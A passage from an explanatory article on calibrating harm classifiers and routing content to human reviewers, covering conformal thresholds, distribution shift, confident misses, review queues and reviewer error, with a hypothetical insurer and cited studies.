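Bista and colleagues tested the method on email, counting spam and phishing as harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails only 11 different scores. A threshold set in the ordinary way for a 1 per cent false alarm rate produced 4 per cent, and neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed that. The conformal threshold produced 0.8 per cent, but its guarantee doesn't cover misses, and the share of harmful emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent, which the researchers considered too low to use.

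The method also assumes that new harmless items are exchangeable with the calibration items, which in practice means they come from the same source. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold for a BERT classifier on one collection of legitimate email and used it on another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1 per cent, twice the target. The difference between the two distributions limits how far the rate can exceed the target, but chat messages and scanned forms differ so much that this limit would be almost meaningless. A change in the base rate of harmful items alone does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the method uses only harmless items for calibration.

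To limit how many harmful files it misses, the insurer needs examples of harmful files. *CORA* (2026), a system for AI agents that operate phones, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out without review. That kind of limit isn't much use to the insurer, because if fewer than 1 per cent of its files are harmful, it could pass every file and still meet a 1 per cent limit. It would do better to limit the share of harmful files that pass, by comparing new files with known harmful ones. A 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 harmful examples, because $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, is above 0.05 with any fewer. If 1 per cent of files are harmful, the insurer would have to check about 1,900 random files to find 19.

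Weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. In the method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), a calibration item counts for more if inputs like it are more common in the new domain. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 1,000 calibration messages read like formal letters, but half of its new inputs do. Each of those 10 messages gets a weight of 50, and each of the others gets about 0.5. The effective sample size is

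$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 40$$

so the 1,000 messages are worth only about 40. Some theoretical bounds are even more pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the largest weight is 21, and such bounds treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

The guarantee is exact only if the deployer knows the correct weights. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) explain in *KMM-CP* that estimated weights can become extreme when the domains barely overlap. One version of their method excludes new inputs that have no close counterpart in the calibration data and corrects only for the rest. An insurer could send those excluded inputs to human reviewers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes similar weights for label shift. Weighting can't correct for concept shift,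 because it doesn't change the verdicts on the calibration items.

### Finding confident misses

Reviewers who see only uncertain items will miss a harmful file that the classifier scores at 0.001. The insurer's cost rule would pass that file. It would also pass a letter whose threat comes after the point where the service cuts off the text, if the rest of the letter scores low.

The system also doesn't learn from these misses. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that only reviewed posts produce new labels, so a classifier that wrongly treats one kind of post as harmless may never get the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm sends some posts to review mainly to learn from them, and allows only one such post in the queue at a time so they don't use up reviewers' capacity.

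The insurer could look for confident misses in three ways. Suppose it passes 9,000 files a day automatically, and 20 of them are harmful. Of those 20, 15 are among 300 scanned letters, a kind of file on which it has never tested the classifier. A second classifier would catch half of the 20 and flag 2 per cent of the harmless files. With these invented figures, the results would be:

| Extra review | Files reviewed per day | Misses found per day |
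|---|---|---|
| Random audit of passed files | 60 | 0.13 |
| All scanned letters | 300 | 15 |
| Files that a second classifier flags | 190 | 10 |

The insurer uses the random audit to estimate how much harm gets through, including in domains it believes it has already tested. The audit finds only about one miss a week, so it does almost nothing to stop harm directly. Measuring a low rate takes hundreds or thousands of checks, but the insurer can combine results from many days.

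*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes better use of a limited number of checks in its daily audits. The company samples widely viewed and high-scoring content more often, but gives even low-scoring content some chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A language model labels the sample, and the company checks those labels against labels from human experts.

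Small labelling errors can distort such an audit. If 0.1 per cent of content is harmful and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are false. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

Here $\theta_L$ is the measured rate of harm, $f$ is the labeller's false-alarm rate and $r$ is the share of harmful items it flags. If the measured rate is 0.19 per cent, $f$ is 0.1 per cent and $r$ is 90 per cent, the true rate is 0.1 per cent. An insurer would need to make the same correction for human auditors.

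Reviewing everything from an untested domain is expensive, but it can catch harmful items whatever their scores. At the insurer's costs, reviewing every item is cheaper than passing every item if more than 1 per cent are harmful. In the example, 5 per cent of the scanned letters are harmful. Reviewing all the letters costs 150 a day and avoids misses that would cost 750. The reviews also produce the labels needed to recalibrate the scores, after which the insurer can automate some decisions. Bista and colleagues likewise recommend full human review at first, and at least 1,000 harmless examples for setting the threshold.

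A second classifier is useful only if it makes different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 30 per cent of harmful files, 9 per cent will get past both when their misses are independent, and 30 per cent when they miss the same files. Two guard models that receive the same OCR text can't recover a threat that the OCR software lost, but a model that reads the page image might. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) found that agreement between specialised models helped a system decide when to abstain, though it tested question answering, not moderation.

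### More items than reviewers can handle

Suppose the cost rule sends 800 files a day to the insurer's eight reviewers, who can each handle 60. They finish 480, so the backlog grows by 320 a day. After five days, 1,600 files are waiting, which is more than three days' work. The three extra checks would send them up to 550 more files a day.

The insurer should prioritize the reviews that save the most. Compared with the cheaper automatic decision, a review saves $\min(50p,\,1-p) - 0.5$. The saving is greatest, at 0.48, when the probability of harm is about 2 per cent, and it falls to 0.1 at 40 per cent. An overloaded insurer could treat each review as if it cost 0.7, which would narrow the review range from 1–50 per cent to 1.4–30 per cent. It should also reserve some capacity for audits, because this calculation omits their value.

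The best order for reviewing items depends on what each kind of error costs. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two review orders, one starting with the comments scored nearest 0.5 and the other with the highest-scoring comments. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and also tested them on comments from news sites. The AUROC was about 0.97 on the Wikipedia comments and about 0.78 on the news comments. Starting with scores near 0.5 gave better overall results in both domains. But their measures don't reflect the insurer's costs, under which a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm and the most valuable reviews are therefore near 2 per cent.

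Fixed thresholds also don't account for queue length. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. They also argue that average harm is a poor guide to what needs review. Two kinds of post can have the same average harm, but review is more useful for the kind that is usually harmless and occasionally very harmful. *QUEST* (2021) simulates moderation queues so that a platform can estimate, before adopting a new threshold, how many extra reviews it would create.

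Reviewers on large platforms can check only a tiny share of the content. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from 2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues used 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day in 2022 to simulate a Twitter review queue that put tweets with high hate scores and high early engagement first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review would have prevented only 24.5 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets, on average across six languages.

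Only 0.29 per cent of the tweets were hateful. About half of these had scores in the top 3.2 per cent, where roughly one in 20 tweets was hateful. To find the rest, reviewers would have had to read many more harmless tweets. Tonneau and colleagues nevertheless estimate that preventing 80 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue, so low staffing was partly a choice.

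### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewer errors change the cost rule considerably. Suppose the insurer's reviewers miss 10 per cent of harmful files and wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless ones. The expected cost of a review is then

$$0.5 + 0.10 \cdot 50p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.55 + 4.95p$$

Review now has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of harm is between about 1.2 and 7.6 per cent. For a file with a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, blocking has an expected cost of 0.70. Review has an expected cost of 2.04, because the reviewer might let a harmful file through. The insurer could block such files first and offer an appeal.

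Good figures for the accuracy of professional moderators are hard to find. Kivlichan and colleagues assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, as did Lykouris and Weng. But *Venire* (2024) reports that moderators disagree with each other at "modest, but concerning rates". It describes a system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree on and sends them to a panel. A panel may reduce individual errors, but it uses several reviewers for one item.

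Showing reviewers the classifier's score can make their judgement less independent. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in, and those with more favourable views of AI corrected fewer of its errors.

Miscalibrated scores add to this problem. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants had difficulty noticing that an AI system's confidence was miscalibrated. Overconfident systems led them to accept bad advice, and underconfident ones to reject good advice. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.02 on a scanned letter may therefore read the letter less carefully, even if the score is reliable only for chat. The insurer could hide the score until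 the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, which would also make that judgement more useful for recalibration.

Microsoft advises customers to use its moderation service to support human judgement instead of fully automating decisions. It recommends training moderators and designing their interface so that they don't rely too heavily on the service's output, and having reviewers help people who believe their content was wrongly flagged. But its examples of human review all begin with flagged content, and a deployer who reviewed only that content would correct false alarms but would not find harmful content that the service missed.
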